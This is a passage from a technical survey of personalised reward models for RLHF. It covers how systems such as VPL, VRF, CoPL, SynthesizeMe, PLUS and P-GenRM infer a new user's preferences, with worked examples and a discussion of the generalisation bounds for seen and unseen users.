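It makes more sense to pull the weights towards the population average. The argument for this uses Bayes' rule, as in the earlier case of a new user who might belong to a majority or a minority. Now each person has their own weight, and the training users show how those weights are distributed. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve with mean m and variance s². Before any answers, the probability of a weight w is proportional to e^(−(w − m)²/2s²). Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability of the user's picks given w. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

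sum over comparisons of −log sigmoid(w × d_j) + (w − m)² / 2s²

The first part is the ordinary loss for the new user's comparisons, and the second is a penalty that is zero at the population average and grows with distance from it. A smaller variance makes the penalty stronger, because a large difference from the average is less plausible if people in the training data were similar. The same holds with K weights, where m is a list of K averages and each weight has its own variance.

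Setting the slope to zero gives a condition for the best weight:

w = m + s² × [(1 − p_1) d_1 + … + (1 − p_k) d_k]

Here p_j is the probability the fitted model gives to the user's choice in comparison j. The estimate starts at the average, and each answer moves it in the direction of the chosen response's features. A surprising answer moves it further than an expected one. Because p_j depends on the fitted weight, the weight appears on both sides of the equation, so a program finds the solution by repeated approximation.

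Suppose, as an invented example, that the average weight on length is +0.8, so people tend to prefer longer responses, and that the variance is 1. A new user always picks the response that is shorter by one unit. Each d_j is then −1, and after k answers the condition becomes w = 0.8 − k × sigmoid(w). After one answer, w is about 0.24, because sigmoid(0.24) is about 0.56 and 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.24. The table also gives results for a narrower and a wider population.

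| Answers | Weight, variance 0.25 | Weight, variance 1 | Weight, variance 4 | P(shorter), variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | −0.61 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.49 | −0.13 | −1.14 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.13 | −0.78 | −1.87 | 68% |

With a variance of 1, the model still predicts the longer response after one answer favouring the shorter one, but switches after two. After five, it is fairly confident in the shorter response, though the fitted weight remains finite. With a variance of 0.25, it still predicts the longer response after five such answers, while with a variance of 4, one answer is enough to change the prediction. The variance therefore matters as much as the mean. A developer can estimate both from the training users' fitted weights, though the weights of users who supplied only a few comparisons are themselves uncertain.

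A penalty towards the average suits most new users better than a penalty towards zero, since people close to the average are usually more common than people far from it. If a new user picks the longer response the first time, the penalty towards the average gives a weight of 1.06 and a 74% chance of the same choice again, while the penalty towards zero, with the same variance of 1, gives 0.40 and 60%. The user in the example is unusual, and a penalty towards zero would have suited them better, giving a weight of −0.40 after one answer and −1.18 after five.

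When a new user has given no answers, the penalised fit returns the population average, the default that Chen and colleagues suggest for new users. The estimate moves away from this default gradually as the user answers, so the system doesn't need an arbitrary cutoff for switching from a generic embedding to a personal one. P-RLHF could produce the same kind of estimate if its designers froze e0 and the rest of the shared model, then fitted an offset for the new user with a penalty on the offset's size.

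A bell curve can be the wrong shape for the distribution of users' weights. An average weight of +0.8 on length could come from a population in which 70% of people have a weight of +2 and 30% have −2, with nobody near the average. A system that modelled the two groups would raise the probability that a new user belongs to the minority from 30% to 76% after one pick of the shorter response, and to 96% after two. Pulling that user's estimated weight towards +0.8 needlessly slows the fit. The Reddit summaries judged purely by length are an extreme case.

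### Learning the starting weights

*One Adapts to Any* introduced Meta Reward Modeling in January 2026. The method uses the same weighted sum of shared features, but instead of keeping a separately trained row of weights for each training user, it learns a single set of starting weights, w_0, that one or a few small corrections should turn into good weights for almost anyone. It borrows from model-agnostic meta-learning, a general technique for training models to adapt quickly to new tasks, and treats each user as a task.

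Training imitates the arrival of a new user again and again. For each training user, the program sets aside 10% of the comparisons as a support set and the remaining 90% as a query set. With 100 comparisons per user, as in one of the Reddit tests, that means about 10 and 90. Each round then has two parts:

- **Inner loop.** Starting from w_0, the program adjusts the weights to the support set with one gradient step, a small move in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.
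- **Outer loop.** The program measures the loss of the adjusted weights on the query set, then changes w_0 and the shared features so that the same procedure would have given a lower loss.

Training scores w_0 by how well the adjusted weights predict comparisons that the adjustment didn't use. A starting point that predicts badly by itself can still be a good one if a single step corrects it. Training also updates the features for this purpose, unlike in RFM and LoRe, where training never simulates the arrival of a new user. For a new user, the system runs the inner loop on their comparisons and leaves w_0 and the features unchanged.

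A single gradient step resembles the penalty towards the average. With a learning rate α, which sets the size of the step, the new weights are

w = w_0 + α × [(1 − p_1) d_1 + … + (1 − p_k) d_k]

This is the earlier condition with w_0 in place of the mean and α in place of the variance, except that p_j now comes from the starting weights instead of the final ones. In the length example, with w_0 = 0.8 and α = 1, one answer moves the weight to 0.11, compared with 0.24 for the penalised fit. Five answers move it to −2.65, compared with −0.78, because the fifth short pick moves the weight as much as the first. α should therefore be smaller for users who give many answers.

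The reported settings leave it unclear how much the gradient step contributes. *One Adapts to Any* gives a plain gradient step in its equations but states that both loops use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. Adam's first step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of how many answers there are or how surprising they are. At the reported rates, that is about 0.001 on PRISM and 0.005 on the Reddit summaries. Unless the starting weights are also tiny, a change this small would reorder only responses that had nearly equal scores. If new users' weights do move this little, most of the method's accuracy must come from the learned features and starting point, which are the same for everybody.

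The ablations, which remove one component at a time, don't show how much of the accuracy comes from adjusting to the new user. Removing meta-learning causes the largest of the three drops in accuracy on unseen users, from 64.9% to 63.1%, but it removes both the learned starting point and the rehearsed adjustment. A test of w_0 alone, with no adjustment for the new user, would answer the question.

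The method uses two features, and *One Adapts to Any* reports that adding more made little difference. Using only two helps with runaway weights, since two weights can't fit an arbitrary set of ten choices. But two weights leave little room to distinguish people, because only their ratio and signs affect which of two responses ranks higher.

### Emphasis on users who are hard to fit

Ordinary meta-learning minimises the total loss over users, so a starting point that suits the majority can score well even if it fails some people badly. Meta Reward Modeling gives more influence to users whose query loss is still high after the inner loop. In each batch of training users, the program sets a threshold τ and multiplies each user's loss L by

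sigmoid((L − τ) / γ)

The published settings use γ = 0.5 and set the threshold τ so that half of the batch counts as hard to fit. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a multiplier of 0.73, and a user 0.5 below it gets 0.27. The smooth curve keeps easy users in training, whereas a strict cut-off would drop them. In the main experiments each batch contains only two users, so "hard to fit" means harder to fit than one other randomly chosen user.

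Removing the extra emphasis on the hardest users lowers accuracy on unseen users by only 0.4 points overall and 0.7 points among the worst-served tenth. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In a test with batches of eight, emphasising the hardest 10% of users gave lower overall accuracy than emphasising the hardest half, and didn't improve results for the worst-served users.

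A user's loss can be high for two reasons. Some users have consistent tastes that the current features and starting weights represent poorly, and giving these users more influence could improve the model for others like them. Other users answer inconsistently, so no weights will predict their choices well. The multiplier depends only on the size of the loss, so it raises the influence of both groups.

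## Inferring a new user's preferences without fitting

A developer can avoid a separate fit for each new user by training a network in advance to turn the user's comparisons into an embedding in one pass. Alternatively, the developer can have a language model describe the user in words and give that description to the reward model.

### An encoder that returns a distribution

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced VPL, which has two networks. The encoder turns a set of comparisons into a bell curve over possible user embeddings, with a mean and a variance for each entry. The decoder is a reward model that takes an embedding along with the prompt and response. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out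 the training objective, which works like this for each training user:

1. The encoder computes a mean and a variance from the user's comparisons.
2. The program draws an embedding at random from that bell curve.
3. The decoder scores the responses with this embedding, which gives a Bradley-Terry loss.
4. The program adds a penalty for the difference between the user's bell curve and a standard one, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry and is the same for everybody.
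5. The program adjusts both networks to lower the total.

The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For one entry with mean μ and variance σ², the divergence is

½ × (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the comparisons contain no information about the user, the encoder can return mean 0 and variance 1 without a penalty. Returning a mean of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25 adds a penalty of 1.44β, so this more definite estimate lowers the total training loss only if it reduces the prediction loss by more than 1.44β.

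When a new user has provided no comparisons, Bayes' rule leaves the estimate at the starting distribution, which in VPL is the standard bell curve. Its mean, a vector of zeros, could therefore serve as a generic embedding. But no loss term trains that vector, whereas L_0 trains e0 in P-RLHF. If the training users form two clusters on either side of zero, the decoder has had little training on the values in between. Averaging the predictions over many random draws from the bell curve would be safer, and would approximate the pooled choices if the curve matches the spread of real users. The developer has to add either rule, because an encoder trained only on people with comparisons hasn't learned what to return for an empty set.

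### When the embedding stops depending on the answers

Kim and Kim found that VPL's encoder can return almost the same bell curve for every user, a failure known as posterior collapse. They suggest two causes. Human feedback is noisy and long texts are hard to compress, so the embeddings are unreliable early in training and the decoder learns to ignore them. The decoder also receives the full prompt and response, which is enough to predict many choices without information about the user. Once the scores no longer depend on the embedding, any information in it adds to the penalty without improving the predictions. The penalty is lowest when the encoder returns the standard bell curve for every user, so a user gets the same predictions after answering twenty questions as before answering any.

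Accuracy alone may not reveal the collapse, because a model that ignores the user can still predict quite well. Kim and Kim test for it more directly by reversing every choice in a user's comparisons, which creates a fictitious user with exactly opposite tastes, and running both sets through the encoder. On a simple simulated dataset about pets, a version built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model passed, giving the two users means with opposite signs. A version built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave both users the same mean and variance. On a harder dataset with two or four types of simulated user, the types merged into one cluster.

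The remedy makes the swap test part of training by adding a loss term that is lowest when the two means point in opposite directions and the variances keep the same pattern. The part for the means sensibly ignores their length, because a set of surprising picks should move an estimate further than a set of expected ones. Passing the swap test shows that the embedding changes with the picks, but not that the change helps predict the next one.

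### Variational Reward Factorization

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces VRF, which combines an encoder with a weighted sum of reward features. VRF splits each training user's comparisons into a reference set for the encoder and a separate target set for testing the resulting weights. Training therefore simulates the arrival of a new user, as in Meta Reward Modeling. VPL's objective, as Kim and Kim write it, uses the same comparisons for both purposes, so it rewards the encoder for reproducing choices already in its input.

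VRF first computes a separate bell curve for each comparison. A language model turns the chosen and rejected responses into vectors, and a small network takes their average, which carries the shared content, and their difference, which carries the direction of the choice. It returns a mean and a variance for each of 64 numbers that describe the user's position in a space of preferences. VRF then merges the k curves, giving more influence to those with a small variance:

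mean = (μ_1/σ_1² + … + μ_k/σ_k²) / (1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_k²)

variance = 1 / (1/σ_1² + … + 1/σ_k²)

If one comparison gives a single entry a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.5, and another gives it a mean of −0.2 and a variance of 2, the merged variance is 0.4 and the merged mean is 0.76, much closer to the mean from the more certain comparison.

The merged variance depends only on the individual variances, so it doesn't increase when comparisons conflict. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 and another gives −1, both with variance 0.5, the merged mean is 0 and the merged variance is 0.25. The merged variance would be the same if the two means agreed perfectly. Lee and colleagues describe two PRISM users with ten comparisons each, one with concentrated tastes and one whose choices spread over five styles, and report more uncertainty for the second. That difference must come from the variances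 of the individual comparisons.

The last step converts the user's position into weights. Each of the K reward features has a prototype, which is also a bell curve in the same space. VRF measures the distance from the user to each prototype as the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, averaged over the 64 entries. It then sets

w_j proportional to e^(−distance_j / τ)

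where the constant τ controls how sharply the weights favour the nearest prototype. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, as in LoRe. With prototypes at 1 and −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, and τ = 1, the user at 0.76 gets weights of 95% and 5%. Doubling the user's uncertainty leaves these weights unchanged, because it adds the same amount to both distances. Uncertainty changes the weights only when the prototypes differ in width, and then it shifts weight towards the wider ones. An uncertain user doesn't automatically get more even weights.

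VRF also has a second measure of uncertainty, which it uses in the loss. For each pair of responses, it computes how much the K features disagree about which response is better, with the user's weights as the averaging weights. If the weighted lead is m and the weighted variance of the features' leads is v, the predicted probability is

sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

In the running example, the two features give A leads of 1.5 and −1.0. User 1 has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the lead is 1.0 and the variance is 1.0. Adjusting for the variance lowers the predicted chance of picking A from 73% to 70%. The adjustment divides the lead by a positive number, so it never changes which response ranks higher. It does weaken the correction from pairs on which the features conflict during training, and it moves the final probabilities closer to 50%. Two people with the same weights get the same adjustment,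 even if one is a newcomer and the other has well-established mixed tastes.

VRF's merging formula divides zero by zero when a user has made no comparisons. Lee and colleagues test it with as few as one comparison and do not specify an output for none. An easy fallback would be the average of the seen users' weights, the default that Chen and colleagues suggest for PAL. A neater fix would be to add one more bell curve to the merge, centred on the average user. The formula would then return that average for an empty set, and a single vague answer would no longer determine the mean alone. During training, VRF does penalise user distributions that differ from an equal mixture of the prototypes. For a user who matches one prototype exactly, the penalty is at most ln K before multiplication by β, however far that prototype is from the centre, whereas VPL's penalty for a distinctive taste grows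 with the square of its distance from the centre.

Inference is much faster than fitting. Once the language model has processed the comparisons, VRF takes 0.6 milliseconds to estimate a user's weights and VPL takes 0.2, while the fitting methods PAL, LoRe and PReF take 83 to 114. The difference is too small to notice for a single new user, but it matters when a service re-estimates a million users, which takes VRF about ten minutes and the slowest fitting method more than 30 hours.

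### Placing a newcomer among similar users

VPL and VRF compare users only indirectly, through what the encoder learned in training. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) looks up similar people explicitly. It builds a graph of users and responses, where each comparison links the user to both the response they picked and the one they rejected. A graph neural network repeatedly updates each user's vector from the vectors of the linked responses, and each response's vector from those of the linked users. After a few rounds, the vectors also reflect indirect connections, such as two people who never judged the same response but both agree with a third. The dot product of a user's vector and a response's vector predicts how much the user likes the response. A language model then uses the user vectors to score responses outside the graph.

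For a new user, CoPL computes an embedding in three steps:

1. It finds seen users who picked the same responses as the newcomer, or who are connected to them through a longer chain of shared picks.
2. It checks how well each of these neighbours' predicted preferences match the newcomer's answers, by adding up log sigmoid(lead of the chosen response) over the k comparisons.
3. It converts the sums into weights that add up to one and averages the neighbours' embeddings with those weights.

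Suppose the newcomer has made two comparisons. One neighbour's vector gives the chosen response a lead of 1 both times, and another's gives it a lead of −1 both times. The log-likelihoods sum to −0.63 and −2.63, which become weights of 88% and 12% if the constant controlling their sharpness is 1. At that setting the weights follow from Bayes' rule: each is the probability that the newcomer shares that neighbour's tastes, assuming that they share one of the neighbours' tastes and that all neighbours were equally likely beforehand. Further answers concentrate the weight on the best match.

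CoPL can find neighbours only if people judge some of the same responses. In one of Choi and colleagues' simulations, 10,000 users each judge eight pairs from a common set of 25,993, so each pair has about three judges. If a newcomer judges eight of those pairs, about 25 earlier judgements will cover the same pairs, which is enough to find some people who agree. In ordinary use, people write their own prompts and receive new responses that nobody else has judged, so a newcomer has no direct or indirect links to other users. A product using CoPL would have to show newcomers a fixed set of questions. The encoders avoid this problem because they work from the text of the responses.

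If a new user has given no comparisons, the system finds no neighbours and their weighted average is undefined. If the system skipped the search and treated all seen users as neighbours, every sum would be zero and the weights would be equal, so the result would again be the average of the seen users.

### Personas induced from comparisons

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) represents the user with text. For each of the user's comparisons, a language model that starts with no information about them guesses which response they picked and explains why. The method keeps only the explanations that led to a correct guess. It does this ten times with random subsets of the comparisons, and selects the set of explanations that best predicts the user's choices in comparisons it has held back. In a single call,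 the language model condenses these explanations into a persona, such as someone who values analytical depth. With the persona in the prompt, the method runs ten more trials to select the past comparisons that work best as examples. The persona and the examples then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new responses.

The method changes no parameters, but it still runs a search for every user. With ten comparisons, the search's twenty trials could take up to about 200 language model predictions, far more computation than an encoder pass. The user has nothing extra to do, and the developer can reuse the resulting prompt, because Ryan and colleagues found that prompts written by one model generally work with others.

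Checking explanations against the user's own choices is a good idea, but a new user supplies few choices, and a wrong explanation still leads to a correct guess about half the time. If the program holds back three comparisons, a set of explanations with no predictive value has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three right. If ten such sets were independent, there would be a 74% chance that at least one got all three right. Ryan and colleagues' benchmark includes only people with at least five comparisons.

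They also compared the personas with what PRISM users had written about the qualities they wanted from a language model. GPT-4o-mini judged that 56% of the personas written by a 70-billion-parameter model strongly matched their own user's statement. The rate was about 46% to 47% for randomly paired users. The personas therefore contain some information about the individual, but most of the matches would have occurred with another user's persona too. Many people want clear and accurate answers, so a persona that mentions these qualities can match a user's statement without distinguishing that user from others.

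Without comparisons, SynthesizeMe has no persona and reduces to an ordinary language-model judge. This judge is also a kind of generic predictor, but the preferences it predicts come from its own training, whereas e0's come from the product's users.

### Learned summaries

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents PLUS, a method in which one language model summarises the user's preferences, characteristics and past conversations, and a reward model uses that summary as an extra input when scoring responses. Instead of searching for a good persona each time, PLUS trains the summariser with reinforcement learning, while the reward model adapts to the summariser's current output. For a new user, the system only has to write a summary.

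PLUS can also draw on material other than preference labels. It could write a useful summary of someone who has talked to an assistant for weeks without ever comparing two responses, whereas VPL, VRF and CoPL would have no input. Joint training of the two models could, however, produce summaries that help prediction without describing the person accurately, so they would be worth checking with the people they describe.

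### A new rubric for every prompt

A single persona poorly describes someone who wants short answers while driving and expressive ones in casual conversation. *P-GenRM*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), therefore generates a new persona for each prompt from a sample of the user's past comparisons and any criteria the user has stated. It then turns the persona into a rubric of weighted criteria and uses the rubric to give each response a numerical score.

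The model first learns to imitate evaluations written by another language model. Reinforcement learning then gives it a reward of 1 for scoring the chosen response higher, plus half of a 0-to-1 rating of how well its evaluation covers the user's stated preferences. Using the stated preferences as a check during training lets the model work without them later. A final stage adds harder pairs. For a user with no comparisons, stated criteria could be the only input. In a preliminary test on a sample of PRISM with OpenAI's o3 as judge, a user's own written instructions raised accuracy from 62.4% to 64.2%, about as much as a persona inferred from their history (64.0%).

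P-GenRM can also borrow from similar users. It groups personas into 50 clusters, assigns the newcomer to the nearest one, and selects the people in it whose personas are most similar. It then scores the response again with each of those people's preferences and computes

final score = average over the user's own rubrics + average over similar users' scores

Both averages count equally, whether the newcomer has supplied three comparisons or a hundred. By contrast, the penalty towards the population average in the previous section has less influence as the user supplies more comparisons. Borrowed scores are also a weak substitute for the user's own data. On PRISM, accuracy was 57.7% with eight similar users and no rubric of the user's own, against 65.3% with a single rubric based on the user's history. Each rubric also needs its own written evaluation, so 16 of the user's own rubrics and eight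 borrowed ones take 24 evaluations for one prompt.

### A profile with no preference labels

The ranker in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* needs no comparisons from anyone. It takes a content profile of the user, which may be a few of their past tweets or questions, or a ready-made summary of their reviews. The language model that generates the responses processes this text, and the user embedding is its internal state at the last word, a vector of 3,584 numbers. A small network with 2.8 million parameters combines this vector with similar ones for the prompt and the response, and returns a score.

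The training labels come from reference texts, which the users wrote or the datasets supply for them. For each prompt, the generator produces 64 candidate responses, and the ranker learns to predict how much each one overlaps with the reference text. This target suits tasks such as writing a headline in someone's style, but it differs from the other methods' targets because people don't necessarily prefer answers that resemble their own writing.

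A swap experiment raises doubts about how much the user embedding contributes. When the researchers gave each user somebody else's data, the overlap score of the selected response changed by at most 0.0008, on scores of roughly 0.17 to 0.26. The same was true of the other trained methods they tested, including VPL, PAL and LoRe. They explain that every candidate was generated with the user's profile in the prompt, so the responses were already personalised before the ranker chose among them. The ranker's good selections therefore can't count as evidence that it infers individual preferences from a profile, though the result doesn't show that these methods would ignore the user in other settings.

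### What users supply and what they can correct

| Method | What the new user supplies | Work for a new user | With no comparisons | Can the user read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | Comparisons | One encoder pass | Standard bell curve, if the developer adds a rule | No |
| VRF | Comparisons | One encoder pass | Undefined | Only if someone labels the prototypes |
| CoPL | Comparisons on items that others have judged | Search for neighbours, then an average | Undefined | No |
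| SynthesizeMe | Comparisons, preferably five or more | About 20 search trials with a language model | Ordinary language-model judge | Yes |
| PLUS | Conversations, comparisons or both | One written summary | Summary of other data, if there is any | Yes |
| P-GenRM | Comparisons, stated criteria or both | A persona and rubric for every prompt | Stated criteria, if there are any | Yes |
| Factorised ranker | Past writing or a profile | One pass over the text | Works normally | The profile, but not the embedding |

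A user can correct a written description without knowing anything about the model. If a summary includes "prefers simple explanations" and the person is an engineer who wanted one only once, they can delete the line. Nam and colleagues present this kind of control as an advantage of PLUS. To correct VPL's embedding, a user would have to supply more comparisons and hope that they shift it the right way. VRF falls between the two. Lee and colleagues had a language model label the prototypes with phrases such as "conversational & natural", and a product could let people adjust the weights on such labels, provided the labels are accurate.

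Editing the persona helps only if the predictions depend on it. SynthesizeMe's prompt also contains the user's past comparisons, which may contradict a corrected persona. With the largest judge that Ryan and colleagues tested, the comparisons alone predicted choices at least as well as the comparisons and persona together, on both datasets. A user who rewrote the persona might therefore see little change. Removing the misleading comparisons as well would be more reliable.

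Written personas can also stereotype users. A language model that has seen someone pick the simpler explanation twice may describe them as a beginner and attribute to them everything it associates with beginners, such as a dislike of technical terms or a wish for encouragement. SynthesizeMe deliberately extrapolates in this way because a handful of comparisons contains little information. The risk is greater if the prompt includes age, religion or nationality. In Ryan and colleagues' tests on PRISM, demographic details helped the smallest judge and made little difference to the largest.

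Average accuracy can hide such mistakes, just as it hides a generic embedding's errors on minorities. An encoder can learn the same associations and apply them without expressing them in text. Because a persona is written out, the user has a chance to notice the mistake if the product shows them the persona.

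## What is proved for seen and unseen users

Methods that learn from comparisons assume that a shared part of the model trained on some people will also suit others. Two research groups have proved limits on the resulting error. Most of these limits apply to the excess error, which is a model's average loss on fresh comparisons minus the loss of the best possible model of the same design. If the excess error is small, more training data of the same kind would help little, but the predictions may still be poor because the design is too simple. A bound can be far above the real error, so a large bound isn't evidence that a model works badly.

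### Two bounds for PAL

Chen and colleagues prove one theorem for seen users and another for unseen users. Both cover PAL-A, the version with ideal points, when the shared mapping f is linear. The unknowns are then a D × D matrix that determines how the model measures distance, K prototypes of D numbers each, and K weights per user. The loss lies between 0 and 1.

With N training users and n comparisons from each, the excess error for seen users is at most about

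√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nn))

This leaves out constant factors, logarithms and a small term that depends on the chosen confidence level. The numerator matches the number of unknowns: D² in the matrix, KD in the prototypes and KN in the table of user weights. The denominator is the total number of comparisons. As N grows, KN outgrows the other terms and the expression approaches √(K/n). The pooled comparisons are then enough to estimate the shared matrix and prototypes accurately, and the remaining error comes from estimating each user's own weights.

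For unseen users, the bound is about

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / n)

The shared-part term, √((D² + DK²)/N), bounds the error from applying a matrix and prototypes learned from N people to the rest of the population. The personal term, √(K/n), bounds the error from fitting a newcomer's weights to n comparisons. The benchmark is demanding because it combines the best shared part for the population with weights chosen with full knowledge of each newcomer's preferences.

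The table shows both expressions for D = 16 and K = 5.

| N | n | Seen users | Shared-part term | Personal term | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Collecting 100 times as many comparisons per person cuts the expression for seen users from 0.50 to 0.05, but the expression for unseen users falls only from 0.76 to 0.31. The shared-part term stays at 0.26 because it depends on the number of people, not on the number of comparisons per person. Recruiting 100 times as many people lowers the shared-part term to 0.03 but leaves the personal term at 0.50.

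The shared-part term doesn't depend on n because the proof treats each training user as a single observation, which is the lowest average loss that any weights can achieve on that user's comparisons. The term is probably pessimistic, since every comparison carries some information about the shared matrix and the bound for seen users divides D² by Nn.

The theorem for unseen users also assumes that a newcomer answers as many comparisons as each training user did. It doesn't directly cover Chen and colleagues' Reddit test, where each training user had at least 1,000 comparisons and newcomers supplied as few as two. If a newcomer answers k comparisons, a developer could make the theorem apply by keeping only k comparisons per training user, and the bound would then hold with k in place of n. Discarding 99% of the data in this way would leave the shared-part term unchanged, which is another sign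 that this term is loose.

### What the prototypes save

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, had already analysed the same model without prototypes, so that each user's ideal point can lie anywhere in the D-dimensional space. They begin with an idealised case in which each answer reveals exactly how much closer one item is to the user's ideal than the other. The problem then becomes a set of linear equations, which needs at least as many equations as unknowns. The shared matrix is symmetric, so it has D(D + 1)/2 separate entries, and each user's ideal point adds D more. Averaged over N users, each person must therefore answer at least

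D + D(D + 1) / (2N)

comparisons. For D = 16, a single user would have to answer 152. With 100 users the average falls to 17.4, and with 10,000 it is barely above 16. Canal and colleagues also construct a set of pairs that reaches this minimum.

One case in the analysis resembles the arrival of a new user. If someone answers exactly D comparisons, the other users' answers must determine the matrix, and that person's D answers then determine their ideal point. Freezing the shared part and then fitting the newcomer's weights follows the same sequence.

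In reality, an answer reveals only which response the person picked, and people are sometimes inconsistent. For that case, Chen and colleagues restate Canal and colleagues' bound for seen users, which is about

√((D² + DN) / (Nn))

As the number of users grows, the bound without prototypes approaches √(D/n), while PAL's bound approaches √(K/n). For D = 16, K = 5, N = 10,000 and n = 20, the full expressions are 0.90 and 0.50. To bring the limiting values down to 0.1, each person would have to answer 1,600 comparisons without prototypes and 500 with them. At D = 768, each person would have to answer 76,800 without prototypes and still 500 with them.

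PAL's saving has two drawbacks. Its benchmark is the best model in which everybody's ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes. If people differ in more ways than these mixtures can represent, this benchmark has a higher loss than Canal and colleagues', so coming close to it is a weaker result. Prototypes also make the optimisation harder. Canal and colleagues can rewrite their model so that every unknown enters linearly, which allows convex algorithms, but PAL multiplies unknown prototypes by unknown weights, so its joint training isn't convex.

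### The bounds at realistic sizes

Chen and colleagues use D = 16 in some simulations, but language models have much wider representations. DistilBERT, a small model they also tested, has D = 768. With K = 5, D² + DK² is then 609,024, so the shared-part term stays above 1 until N passes about 609,000. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about any smaller training population. For the roughly 1,500 people in PRISM, the term is about 20.

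The omitted constants raise the threshold further. The full theorem multiplies the shared-part term by 18L, where L is the steepest slope of the loss function. If L is 1, the threshold is about 197 million people at D = 768 and still about 213,000 at D = 16.

Much of the difficulty comes from the D². Chen and colleagues follow Canal and colleagues in allowing every entry of the shared matrix to be as large as some constant, so the matrix's overall size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can reach D. A developer who assumes the size is at most √D could replace D² with D. The identity matrix, which leaves distances unchanged, has that size. Ignoring constants, the threshold at D = 768 would fall to about 20,000 people, still many times the number of people in PRISM.

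The bounds are therefore more useful for deciding what data to collect than for estimating accuracy. In the bounds, having too few people leads to a different error from having too few comparisons per person.

### Variation within and between people

Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming ideal points, prototypes or a linear map. They fix a single predictor before looking at the data, then measure its average loss on n comparisons from each of N people. Their Proposition 1 bounds the difference between this average and the predictor's average loss over the whole population.

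Ordinary formulas for sampling error don't apply, because ten comparisons from one person are less varied than ten from ten different people. The proposition therefore splits the variation in loss into two parts. V_within measures how much one person's losses vary from comparison to comparison, averaged over people. V_between measures how much people's average losses differ from one another. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the measured loss and the population loss is at most

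[g + √(g² + 18gN × (V_within/n + V_between))] / (3N), where g = ln(2/δ)

More comparisons per person shrink only the contribution of V_within. More people shrink the whole expression.

Suppose that V_within is 0.05 and V_between is 0.02 (both invented for illustration), and that δ is 0.05, for 95% confidence. Then g is 3.69, and the bound for various ways of collecting data is:

| People | Comparisons per person | Total | Bound on the gap |
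|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.297 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.057 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.024 |
| 100 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.053 |

With 1,000 comparisons in total, the bound is less than half as large when 1,000 people give one each as when 100 people give ten each. Even with unlimited comparisons from 100 people, the bound would still be 0.053. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a developer with a fixed budget should ideally collect one comparison from each of as many people as possible, though they accept that this may not be feasible.

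These figures use a rescaled loss. The usual loss, −log sigmoid, has no upper limit, so Barreto and colleagues cap it at a large value and divide by that value. If the cap is 10, a gap of 0.024 corresponds to 0.24 on the usual scale, where guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69.

Proposition 1 applies better to testing than to training, because a finished model doesn't depend on the test data. With the same variances, a test on 30 unseen users could guarantee the average loss only to within 0.12, no matter how many comparisons each user supplied.

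V_between depends on the predictor as well as on the population. Suppose 70% of people value A over B by 1, and the other 30% value B over A by 1. The best user-blind model predicts a 59% chance of picking A for everybody, and its average loss on this pair is 0.62 for the majority and 0.80 for the minority. A model that uses each person's true preference has an average loss of 0.58 for both groups, so V_between falls from 0.006 to zero. Barreto and colleagues point out that personalisation may reduce variation between users in this way. Personalisation can also increase the variation. If the minority valued B over A by 3 instead of 1, their choices would be much easier to predict than the majority's, and V_between would rise from 0.001 under the user-blind model to 0.032 under the personalised one.

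### From a fixed predictor to a trained model

Training chooses the predictor with the lowest measured loss from a huge number of candidates. The more candidates there are, the likelier it is that one of them has a low measured loss by luck. Barreto and colleagues' Proposition 2 allows for this. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess error of the chosen predictor is at most

2 × ( [g + √(g² + 18gN × (V_within/n + V_between))] / (3N) + 2α ), where g = ln(2C/δ)

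The covering number C measures how varied the candidates are. It is the size of the smallest set of predictors such that every candidate's loss is always within α of the loss of some predictor in the set. The bound holds for every α, so we can use the α that gives the lowest bound. The factor of 2 appears because the chosen predictor's measured loss may be too low while the best predictor's is too high. The bound uses the variances of the most variable candidate, which makes it even more conservative.

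The bound depends on the logarithm of the covering number, so it grows slowly as the covering number increases. With 1,000 people giving one comparison each and the variances used above, the bound is 0.084 for a choice among 1,000 predictors and 0.111 for a choice among a million.

Language models have far more possible settings than that. Barreto and colleagues train a model with two billion parameters. If each parameter could take 100 values, ln C could be as high as 9.2 billion, and the bound would fall below 1 only with more than 12 billion people. Many of those settings give almost the same predictions, so the true covering number may be much smaller, but Barreto and colleagues don't calculate it for this model. Their general estimate of the covering number is even larger, because its exponent multiplies the number of users by the number of possible prompts and pairs of responses.

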